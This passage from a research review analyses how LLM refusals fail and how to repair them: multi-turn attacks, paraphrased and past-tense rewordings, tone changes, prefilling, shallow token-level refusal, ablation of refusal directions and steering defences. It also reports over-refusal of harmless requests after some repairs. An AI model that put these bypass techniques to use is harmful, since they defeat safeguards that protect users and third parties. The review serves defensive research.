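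The 0% figures do not hold in conversations with several turns. When Pratap and colleagues spread the harmful aim over four innocent-looking messages, the models that had refused every single-message prompt complied between 5% (OLMo) and 75.7% (DeepSeek) of the time. A program monitoring the conversations flagged only 12% of the successful attacks, and 15% of the conversations in which no attack succeeded.

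### Prompts that have already survived

Public collections of jailbreaks are a biased sample of fluent jailbreaks because they overrepresent prompts that survive small changes. People share and reuse prompts that work for them, often with new requests and on new versions of a model, so a prompt that breaks at the first small change is unlikely to be included.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Twenty-eight user accounts had each kept refining prompts for more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

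GCG suffixes go through no such selection. In most experiments, researchers damage them right after the search that produces them. PAIR prompts are also newly generated, and PAIR stops at its first success, so we expect some of its prompts to barely work. A fairer test would compare how well public jailbreaks survive damage with how well suffixes do when those suffixes have already worked on several models and many requests. Without that test, we can't rule out that some of the sturdiness in the audit by Pratap and colleagues comes from selection rather than fluent wording.

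Popularity also has a cost for the attacker, because developers can read the same forums.

### Paraphrases that revive a blocked jailbreak

Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the shared prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, combining each with questions on 13 forbidden topics. The topics included legal and financial advice, which the model often gave even without a jailbreak prompt.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
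|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with a typical jailbreak added than the same question alone. It even refused to work out 1 + 1 when the sum came with one of the blocked prompts. This suggests that OpenAI had trained the model, or set up some program around it, to recognise the jailbreak prompts themselves and refuse them whatever the question.

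If so, changing the wording should help an attacker, and it did. Shen and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase them with two different instructions, and added typos to between 1% and 10% of the words.

| Change to the prompt | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translated and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Paraphrased, first instruction | 37.6% | 68.7% |
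| Paraphrased, second instruction | 35.9% | 71.4% |
| Typos in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Typos in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Typos in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |

On average, it took seven to ten altered versions of a prompt to find one that did better than the original, so most single paraphrases didn't help. The success rates in the table probably describe versions the researchers kept because they worked. Even these did slightly worse on average than asking the question with no jailbreak, which got an answer 41.6% of the time, and only the better prompts became useful jailbreaks again.

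### Paraphrases that weaken a jailbreak

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, found that paraphrasing worked against the attacker. Their defence, also called GuardrailAgent, first checks whether a prompt resembles any in a library of known jailbreaks, then compares it with descriptions of known strategies. To attack it, they took 1,440 jailbreak prompts for ChatGLM3-6B, a small model from 2023, and had GPT-4o mini replace words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping as soon as a prompt no longer resembled any in the library.

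| | Original prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Got past both checks on the prompt | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Also jailbroke the model | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Most of this fall came from better detection, but the paraphrased prompts that got past the checks also worked less often. Only 20 of those 48 (42%) jailbroke the model, compared with about 71% of the original prompts that got past. Had the paraphrased prompts done as well, the overall success rate would have been 2.4% instead of 1.4%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the changes that made a prompt look unfamiliar also removed some of what made it effective.

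That explanation is plausible, but the prompts may not all have been fluent. The total of 1,440 matches nine attacks on 160 requests each. The nine attacks in the main tests included GCG and Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Replacing words with synonyms would ruin an encoded request for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Results for each attack would show how much the replacements weakened the fluent prompts.

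Shen and colleagues kept paraphrasing until a prompt worked better, while Chang and colleagues kept paraphrasing until it looked different. Paraphrasing can hide a jailbreak from a system that recognises its wording, but it can also spoil the framing that gets the model to comply. Hiding the wording helps only if someone has blocked the original, and spoiling the framing may not matter to an attacker who can discard the failures.

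### Asking in the past tense

The edits so far changed prompts that already contained a jailbreak. Rewording a plain request instead tests whether a model that has learned to refuse a request in one form also refuses it in another.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a very simple rewording, which was to turn a request into a question about the past. In the library example, "Who is the murderer?" might become "How did readers work out who the murderer was?" They had GPT-3.5 reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench this way, up to 20 times each, and counted a success if any of the responses was harmful. They then did the same with the future tense. The table gives the results with GPT-4 as the judge, except for the last column, which uses Llama 3 70B.

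| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% | 51% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 39% | 82% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% | 56% |
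| o1-mini | 3% | 45% | 84% | 50% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% | 50% |

The rise from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o comes from both rewording the requests and trying each one 20 times. A single past-tense version of each request succeeded 57% of the time, so rewording accounts for most of the rise, and the other 19 attempts added 31 points. Each attempt used a new rewrite and a new random response. Andriushchenko and Flammarion don't say whether they also sent each direct request 20 times, which would be the proper baseline for the 88%.

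Twelve requests failed on all 20 tries. If every request had had a 57% chance of succeeding on each try, practically none would have failed every time, so the rewording must work very well on some requests and badly on others. It did best on hacking, fraud and economic harm, and worse on harassment, disinformation, sexual content and requests for something very specific, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. Asking how people did something in the past suits requests for a method better than requests for a poem.

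That also makes it debatable whether the rewording keeps the meaning. Someone who asks how people used to commit a fraud may want history, and a general answer could be acceptable. An attack succeeded if a judge rated the answer specific enough to fulfil the original request, and the judges' ratings often differed. On Phi-3 Mini, the GPT-4 judge counted twice as many successes as the Llama 3 judge. The two o1 models, which reason before they answer, tended to give less specific responses, so the high attack success rates against them probably overstate the harm.

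The future-tense results show that tense matters. The same model produced both sets of rewrites, with the same number of attempts, yet past-tense requests succeeded more often on every model, by 48 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions under the future-tense heading, presumably a copying mistake, since the results are so different.) But future-tense requests still succeeded much more often than direct ones on most models, so some of the effect may come from turning a command into a question or from trying 20 different wordings. Rewriting each request 20 times as a present-tense question would test this.

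Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons for the difference between the tenses. Developers may have trained the models on more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. They also point out that refusal training in English carries over quite well to other languages. They suspect, though they didn't examine the models' activations, that models represent a sentence similarly across languages but differently across tenses.

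They also compared the past tense with GCG suffixes made on Vicuna. With Llama 3 as the judge, both methods succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5. On GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded on 1% and the past tense on 65%. The changes between the two models stopped the suffixes from transferring but did not protect against a change of tense. R2D2, which its developers had trained specifically to resist GCG, was the most vulnerable of all the models to past-tense requests.

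All these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are dated. The audit by Pratap and colleagues provides limited evidence on newer models. Its rewrites included changes of tense, and the four resistant models still answered at most 1.5% of the time. But the audit rewrote public jailbreaks rather than plain requests. It also counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the seven rewrites worked, so it would miss a change of tense that worked on its own.

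### Teaching a model to refuse the past tense

The weakness was easy to repair on GPT-3.5. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned the model on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a short refusal. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They tested it on the other 50 requests, again with up to 20 attempts, and measured how often it wrongly refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

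| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests that weren't in the training data, so the model had learned something more general than a list of forbidden questions. This supports the view that the original refusal training contained too few past-tense examples. If the model had been unable to recognise harm in a past-tense question, a few hundred examples would probably not have been enough.

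The increase in wrong refusals depended on how many ordinary conversations were mixed in with the refusals. Every mixture contained 394 refusals, with about 19,300 ordinary conversations when refusals made up 2% of the total and about 900 when they made up 30%. With 19,300 ordinary conversations, wrong refusals only doubled, from 3% to 6%, but about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

The harmless requests in this test matched the harmful ones in topic but were not in the past tense. A model could therefore reach 0% attack success by learning to refuse any question about how people once did something dubious, which would make it useless to a historian of crime. Harmless questions about history would be a harder test of the repair.

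### Changing the tone

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) changed the tone of requests rather than their tense. They rewrote harmful prompts in eleven styles, including fearful, curious, polite and threatening, using fixed templates for some versions and GPT-4.1 for more natural ones. They sent the prompts to 16 models at temperature zero and report that style raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points.

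That figure appears to count a prompt as successful if any of the eleven styles worked. Individual styles succeed far less often. The table averages the published results over the 16 models. HarmBench and MultiJail are sets of harmful requests, while JailbreakHub comes from the collection by Shen and colleagues.

| Source of prompts | Original wording | Average single style | GPT-4.1 rewrites, apparently any style | Rewrites made neutral again |
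|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 4.7% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 7.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 11.3% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

Rewriting a prompt in a single style did not help on average. On HarmBench, only the curious, fearful and compassionate styles did better than the original wording, and by no more than about three points. The other eight did worse, and the hostile ones were among the worst. Most of the rise therefore comes from making eleven attempts instead of one.

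Gains and losses partly cancel out in these averages. Curious versions of the HarmBench requests succeeded in 13.8% of cases, including 9.0% in which the original wording had failed. Both wordings therefore worked in only 4.8% of cases, and the curious version must have failed in about 5.6% where the original had worked. At temperature zero, little of this can come from random sampling. The curious tone changed which requests the models answered much more than it changed how many they answered.

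On JailbreakHub, the original prompts worked about a third of the time, and restyling them cut the average success rate by nearly two thirds. If these were mostly complete jailbreaks, the new tone probably disrupted the role-play or instructions they relied on. An arbitrary change can also lower the success rate more for prompts that often work than for prompts that nearly always fail.

As a defence, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite the styled prompts in neutral language before the target model saw them. Attack success fell to about its starting level on HarmBench and well below that level on JailbreakHub. They regard this as causal evidence that style drives the attacks. But rewriting eleven versions of a prompt in neutral language also makes them nearly identical, which removes most of the attacker's extra chances. Comparing each styled prompt with its own neutral version, with one attempt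 each, would show how much of the protection comes from removing the style.

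## Is refusal only a few tokens deep?

Refusal is largely a few tokens deep, in the sense that refusal training changes the first few tokens of a response much more than the rest. The evidence is best for Llama 2 and other small chat models. But researchers also call refusal "shallow" when it depends on a few components inside the model, or when it covers only some ways of phrasing a request. A model's refusal can be shallow in one of these senses but not the others.

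The first word of the library chatbot's response might settle whether it reveals the murderer, but that choice could still depend on thousands of components, and the chatbot could recognise the question however a reader words it. Another chatbot might be able to stop at any point in its answer, but rely on a single attention head to do so and not recognise the question when a reader asks it in the past tense.

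### Comparing two models token by token

To find where training changed a model, researchers compare its next-token probabilities with those of its base model, the version from before it learned to chat and refuse. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position $t$ of a response, it is

$$D_t=\sum_{v}p_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

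where $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, and the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as they differ.

Suppose a reader asks the library's chatbot who the murderer is, and only three tokens are possible at each position:

| Response so far | Possible next tokens | Chat model | Base model | KL divergence |
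|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | I / The / Well | 90% / 5% / 5% | 10% / 50% / 40% | 1.76 |
| The gardener | did / killed / was | 60% / 30% / 10% | 50% / 35% / 15% | 0.02 |

The first figure is $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.5}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.4}$. The chat model nearly always opens with "I", as in "I can't give away the ending". But if its response begins "The gardener", it continues almost exactly as the base model would.

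In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in real models. They had a jailbroken model write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, then measured the divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each token of those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Chat training also changes tone and formatting, so some of this divergence may have nothing to do with refusal.

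### Changing the opening

Experiments that change how a response begins are more informative. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. With four other refusal openings, both models' rates were between about 3% and 16%.

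A base model is trained on many refusals, and text that begins by declining seldom goes on to comply. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal. The trained models' responses did begin in very uniform ways, and 96.1% of the Llama 2 chat model's responses to these requests started with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The reverse experiment is to write the start of a harmful answer for the model and let it continue, which researchers call prefilling. Without prefilling, the Llama 2 chat model almost never gave a harmful answer. It did so 42.1% of the time with the first five tokens written for it, and 57.0% with forty. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, but the model still avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time after forty, so something beyond the opening must have been preventing harmful answers. The attention-blocking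 experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues also support this conclusion.

Qi and colleagues also studied how fine-tuning removes refusals. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its probabilities most at the first few tokens of the response. They then fine-tuned the model with a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens and a weak one for later tokens. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting the opening preserved most refusals, which is hard to explain unless refusal depends heavily on those first tokens.

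### Teaching a model to turn back

If refusal training doesn't affect the later tokens, developers can train on those too. Qi and colleagues further trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In half of the cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model had to stop and refuse partway through. They also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier responses, to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

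| Attack on Llama 2 chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, so the training made refusal deeper by this measure. Ordinary answers got only slightly worse. In a standard comparison with an older model, judges preferred the chat model's answers 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after it.

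The training nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks, the kind of attack it simulated. GCG attacks still succeeded roughly a third to a half as often as before.

Extra training on ordinary refusals doesn't have this effect. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on more plain refusals, and prefilling still succeeded 75% to 84% of the time. When they used recovery examples instead, success fell to between 4% and 21%, depending on how much of the harmful answer they wrote. So it matters where refusals appear in the training examples, as well as how many there are.

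### Why does training stay near the start?

Refusal may be only a few tokens deep partly because ordinary training data contains almost no responses that start to help with a crime and then decline. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write such responses. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, so once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

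Lyu and colleagues add an explanation based on how much a model can learn from each token. They call it autoregressive consistency, meaning that a model tends to continue whatever its response has started. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is therefore 90 times stronger when $p$ is 10% than when it is 99%. Once a refusal is under way, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so it learns little from the later tokens.

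They turn this into a theorem about supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. It assumes that beyond some position, the base model is almost certain of every next token, whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer. It also assumes that the model's predictions change smoothly with its weights, that the training signal has an upper limit, and that the training steps are small enough given how many are taken. Under these assumptions, training leaves the next-token probabilities beyond that position close to the base model's.

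The doubtful assumption is that later tokens are nearly certain. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at roughly 0.5. For a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, the bound on how strongly a later position can respond to training contains the factor $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. This factor is 0.14 when the probability is 99%, but 1 when it is 50%, which doesn't reduce the bound at all. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a softer version of the assumption. The mechanism may still operate in a weaker form, but the theorem doesn't establish it for these models.

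Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that the training signal weakens along the response because later tokens affect fewer subsequent predictions. On Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a divergence of about 1.8 near the start and 0.5 further on. They also looked for tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, which they take as signs of unfinished training. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, so they are at best an indirect sign of unfinished safety training. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, and that mismatch may explain some of the differences.

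Bach and colleagues agree with Lyu and colleagues that learning concentrates near the start of the response and that developers should train directly on later positions. They disagree about why the later positions learn so little. Bach and colleagues attribute it to the position itself, while Lyu and colleagues attribute it to how predictable the tokens there are. Recovery training helps distinguish these explanations, because a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer comes late but is very hard to predict. Training on a few hundred such examples had a large effect, which fits the predictability explanation better.

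Predictability also suggests that the opening isn't special. Lyu and colleagues wrote the start of a refusal, interrupted it at a random point with a short harmful passage, and let the model continue. This succeeded 77% to 86% of the time on the Llama 2 model with extra plain refusals, about as often as prefilling. An attacker can't do this through an ordinary prompt, since it requires writing part of the response. But the result means that a refusal opening doesn't commit the model to refusing, and that the opening usually determines the outcome only because nothing later interrupts it.

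Recovery training reduced the success rate of these interruptions to 18–34%. Training on the interruptions themselves, using the most damaging of several positions each time, reduced it to 3–6%.

### Does shallow refusal make suffixes fragile?

Shallow refusal helps explain why suffixes like GCG's exist. If refusal depends mainly on the opening of the response, a suffix can succeed largely by making the model likely to open with agreement. We can't tell from the KL analysis how many characters of the suffix we can change before that opening becomes unlikely, because the analysis describes the response, and the answer depends on how the model processes the prompt.

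Two earlier results suggest that depth isn't the main cause of fragility. GCG's suffixes break more easily under typos than PAIR's fluent prompts do, even though both attack the same models, with the same depth of refusal. The gibberish prompts that Cherepanova and Zou made to elicit harmless sentences were also fragile, even though they didn't involve refusal.

Deeper refusal could still make working suffixes rarer and, contrary to what we might expect, more fragile. Suppose a model can refuse at only one point, and a suffix gets past that point 99% of the time. An edit that lowers this to 90% reduces the suffix's success rate by nine percentage points. Now suppose the model can refuse at ten independent points, and the suffix gets past each of them 99% of the time. It succeeds 90% of the time overall, but an edit that lowers its chance at each point to 90% reduces its overall success rate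 to 35%.

The published experiments measure only how rare they become. All of these tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model:

| Training and source | Requests | GCG success before | GCG success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples, Qi and colleagues | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Recovery examples, Qi and colleagues | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Recovery examples, Bach and colleagues | AdvBench | 51.0% | 1.6% |
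| Penalties on base-favoured tokens, Bach and colleagues | AdvBench | 51.0% | 0.4% |
| Interrupted refusals, Lyu and colleagues | HarmBench | 34.5% | 2.5% |

The results for recovery examples differ by a factor of twelve on AdvBench. The 51.0% figure has a standard deviation of 42.9 percentage points, so the tests behind it must have varied widely. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, although attack success fell in every row.

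We could test whether deeper refusal changes how fragile jailbreak suffixes are by damaging two sets, those that still work after recovery training and those that work on the original model, and comparing how many in each set stop working. A lower success rate for the search doesn't measure fragility.

### How many components does refusal need?

A model could refuse at every token and still depend on one small part of its network to do so, and some research suggests that refusal is concentrated in this way. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites work that traced refusal to about 50 attention heads in Llama models, and other work in which changing a single neuron was enough to bypass it.

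In their own experiment, they tested whether the training method determines how concentrated refusal is. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B each in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that reason about whether a request is safe before responding, and ORPO, a preference optimisation method.

To find which components affected refusal, they used activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one prompt into the model's run on another and measures how much refusal changes. They compared attention heads with MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

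Where refusal happens in a model depends on both the training method and the original model. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning was an attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33). After reasoning training, it was an MLP near the output that promoted refusal (+0.90), and after ORPO the effects were spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly, with effects between +0.24 and +0.47, while reasoning training made it uneven. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under all three methods.

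The table shows how the same models behaved. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests. The StrongREJECT test mixes direct requests with role-play, encodings and other simple attacks. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak success | StrongREJECT success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
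| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Ordinary | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

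How evenly refusal is spread within a model seems to be a poor guide to how well the model resists jailbreak prompts. Nguyen and colleagues think the ordinary Llama and Gemma models were vulnerable to role-play and similar attacks because refusal was concentrated in attention heads, but their Gemma results don't fit this well. Ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal evenly in Gemma, yet disguised requests succeeded 44.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.4% after ORPO. In Llama, a single MLP had by far the largest effect after reasoning training, yet that model resisted StrongREJECT much better than the ordinary one.

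The shallowness of refusal may matter more to someone who can edit the model. In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a few directions in model activations that separate harmful from harmless requests, across 21 chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then removed individual directions at one layer in six of the models. In four of the six, removing at least one of these directions clearly reduced refusals, while removing a random direction had little effect.

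The direction that mattered varied by model. It was the refusal direction in Qwen 2.5 7B and SOLAR, and the direction along which activations varied most in Llama 3.1. In one Mistral model, removing any of the three tested directions worked. Refusal can therefore depend on very little at a given layer, but what it depends on can differ between models. The two models without a clear reduction don't prove that refusal depends on more than this, because Arditi and colleagues used a stronger test, removing a direction at every layer.

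Lee and colleagues combine such measurements into a fragility score:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\bigl(1-|\cos\theta_\ell|\bigr)$$

For each layer $\ell$ of $L$, $d_\ell$ is the distance between harmful and harmless requests along the direction the researchers found, and $\theta_\ell$ is the angle between that direction and the refusal direction. A model scores high if the two kinds of request are far apart in late layers, along a direction that points away from the refusal direction.

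They tested the score by fine-tuning models on harmless examples, which can weaken refusal by accident. Among the models that were safe before fine-tuning, Gemma 2 9B had the lowest score. After training on 200 examples, it complied with 68% of harmful requests on average, while the others complied with all of them. But only about five models qualified, so the lowest scorer had about a one in five chance of being the exception by luck. Gemma also complied with every request after training on some smaller sets. The test changed the models' weights, so we can't tell from it whether a high score goes with fragile jailbreaks or fragile refusals of prompts.

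### Assessing a request before answering

Deeper refusal would not obviously cover more phrasings, though it would be more valuable if it did. A model that has learned to break off a harmful answer must still recognise that the answer is harmful, and the past-tense results suggest that this recognition can fail after a simple rewording. Models that assess a request before responding might do better, because they have a chance to work out what an unusually phrased request means.

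In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to write a line about the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. They used reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched the known nature of the conversation. They tested the models on harmful requests spread over several messages, including attacks written by people.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
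|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Safe responses, instructions only | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Safe responses, trained | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| Safe responses to human-written attacks, original model | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| Safe responses to human-written attacks, trained | 58.5% | 75.2% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests refused, original model | 30.0% | 15.6% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests refused, trained | 54.4% | 56.8% |

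The first three rows are averages over five sets of attacks. The gains are large, but the trained models also refused more than half of the harmless requests in one test, so part of the improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

The divergence between the trained model and the same model with only the instructions was spread over the positions where the assessment would be. It peaked near where the decision would be and then faded. Ma and colleagues conclude that training moved the effect from a brief refusal opening to the whole deliberation. However, they measured the divergence on the original model's responses, which were ordinary replies with no assessment or decision, so the position of the peak is hard to interpret.

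They also overwrote the decision to see how the reply changed. A forced "refuse" made even the untrained models perfectly safe, just as a refusal opening did for the base models. A forced "comply" made the untrained models much less safe but had a smaller effect on the trained ones, so training had changed the replies as well as the decisions. Leaving the short decision line out of training removed most of the benefit, much more than leaving out the assessment did.

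In a further test, the researchers forced the model's decision to be "refuse" and then wrote the start of a harmful reply after it. The trained Llama model resisted much better than the untrained one, but the trained Qwen model resisted only slightly better. On the human-written attacks, however, Qwen had improved more, by 53 percentage points compared with 21 for Llama. If extra depth after the decision had produced those gains, we would expect Llama to have improved more, though the two models also differ in other ways.

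Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, worked with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Their training rewards reasoning that identifies a harmful request, contains nothing harmful itself and agrees with the final answer. They tested direct requests, rewrites by PAIR and rewrites that use persuasion. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, compared with STAR-1, which fine-tunes a model on examples of safe reasoning:

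| Model | Direct requests, safe | PAIR rewrites, safe | Persuasive rewrites, safe | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% | 48.6% | 49.8% | 24.6 |
| STAR-1 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 45.4 |
| SAVeR² | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.9 |

The original model was unsafe about half the time whether or not the request had been reworded, so this result is weak evidence that training protects against rewording. STAR-1 did nearly as well on the reworded requests with a much lower score for its reasoning. That score rates the reasoning text, not how far training changed the later token probabilities.

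The version with near-perfect results also wrongly refused 47.7% of harmless requests in a separate test, compared with 4.7% for the original model. With extra training to prevent this, it wrongly refused 22.3% and was safe on 96.5% of the direct and rewritten requests combined.

Some evidence favours training on later tokens. Lyu and colleagues found that training on interrupted refusals cut PAIR's success rate from 7.5% to 1.0%, or from 15 of 200 requests to two, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. But they compared the result with the original model, and further training on plain refusals might have achieved some of the same reduction.

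The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues is closer to a controlled test of reasoning, because the ordinary and reasoning versions of each model were trained from the same base on the same requests. Reasoning cut success on StrongREJECT from 34.3% to 6.7% for Llama and from 31.0% to 7.9% for Gemma. On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, it lowered success by only 2.5 and 5.6 percentage points, and it didn't help Qwen at all. ORPO, which involved no reasoning, reduced success on those requests far more in all three models, though it used a different set of training examples.

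## Does repairing one failure protect against similar prompts?

Repairing one failure often protects against similar prompts, but it also tends to make the model refuse harmless ones. Small open models that learn to refuse a set of harmful requests usually refuse rewordings of them too, and many also start to refuse innocent questions that share words or layout with the harmful requests.

Repairing one failure can show what a model has learned to refuse. Suppose a library trains its chatbot not to answer "Who is the murderer?" If a reader can still find out by asking "Who did it?", the chatbot has learned to avoid a particular wording. If it refuses both questions but also won't say where the murder mysteries are, it has learned to avoid the whole topic. Earlier repairs failed in both ways. GPT-3.5 refused well-known jailbreak prompts but not paraphrases of them, and fine-tuning it on past-tense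 requests made it refuse harmless requests more often.

### Thirty prompts around each failure

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error. The researchers sent 15,314 harmful prompts from public datasets to eight open models at temperature zero. A classifier identified the harmful answers, a judge model ranked them, and the researchers chose the 50 clearest failures for each model. The two examples printed in the paper are plain harmful questions, so at least some of these failures are not jailbreaks in the strict sense.

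For each failure, another language model writes 29 similar prompts. The examples below are invented.

| Type of prompt | Number | Library version |
|---|---|---|
| Original failure | 1 | Who is the murderer in this novel? |
| Paraphrase | 10 | Which character turns out to be the killer? |
| French or Spanish translation | 2 | Qui est le meurtrier dans ce roman ? |
| Different punctuation | 3 | Who is the murderer, in this novel?? |
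| Swapped capitals | 1 | wHO IS THE MURDERER IN THIS NOVEL? |
| Spelling or grammar mistake | 3 | Who is the murdrer in this novel? |
| Harmless, same structure | 5 | Who is the narrator in this novel? |
| Harmless, same key words | 5 | Why do so many novels have murderers in them? |

A good repair makes the model refuse the first 20 prompts and answer the last ten.

Before any repair, the five models with published results refused between 18% and 40% of the first 20 prompts. These included the original prompt, which had got an answer each time, so the models must have refused roughly 19% to 42% of the variants. A fair number of the failures therefore depended on exact wording. This is partly because Canesse and colleagues selected prompts that the models had answered, which favours wordings that only just got through.

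### What the patches changed

The repairs in this test are patches that change a model's activations while it runs and leave its weights alone. All four push activations towards refusal, but they differ in when and how hard they push. AST, the simplest, adds the same vector for every prompt:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation, $\mathbf{r}$ a refusal direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. CAST adds the vector only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to those of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer adds $\lambda\Delta\mathbf{h}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $\Delta$ is a matrix that maps harmful prompts' activations close to $\mathbf{r}$ and ordinary harmless ones close to zero. AdaSteer combines a push towards refusal with one that counteracts it on harmless prompts, and adjusts both for each prompt.

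Each cell of the table gives the share of harmful prompts the model refused, followed by the share of harmless prompts it refused.

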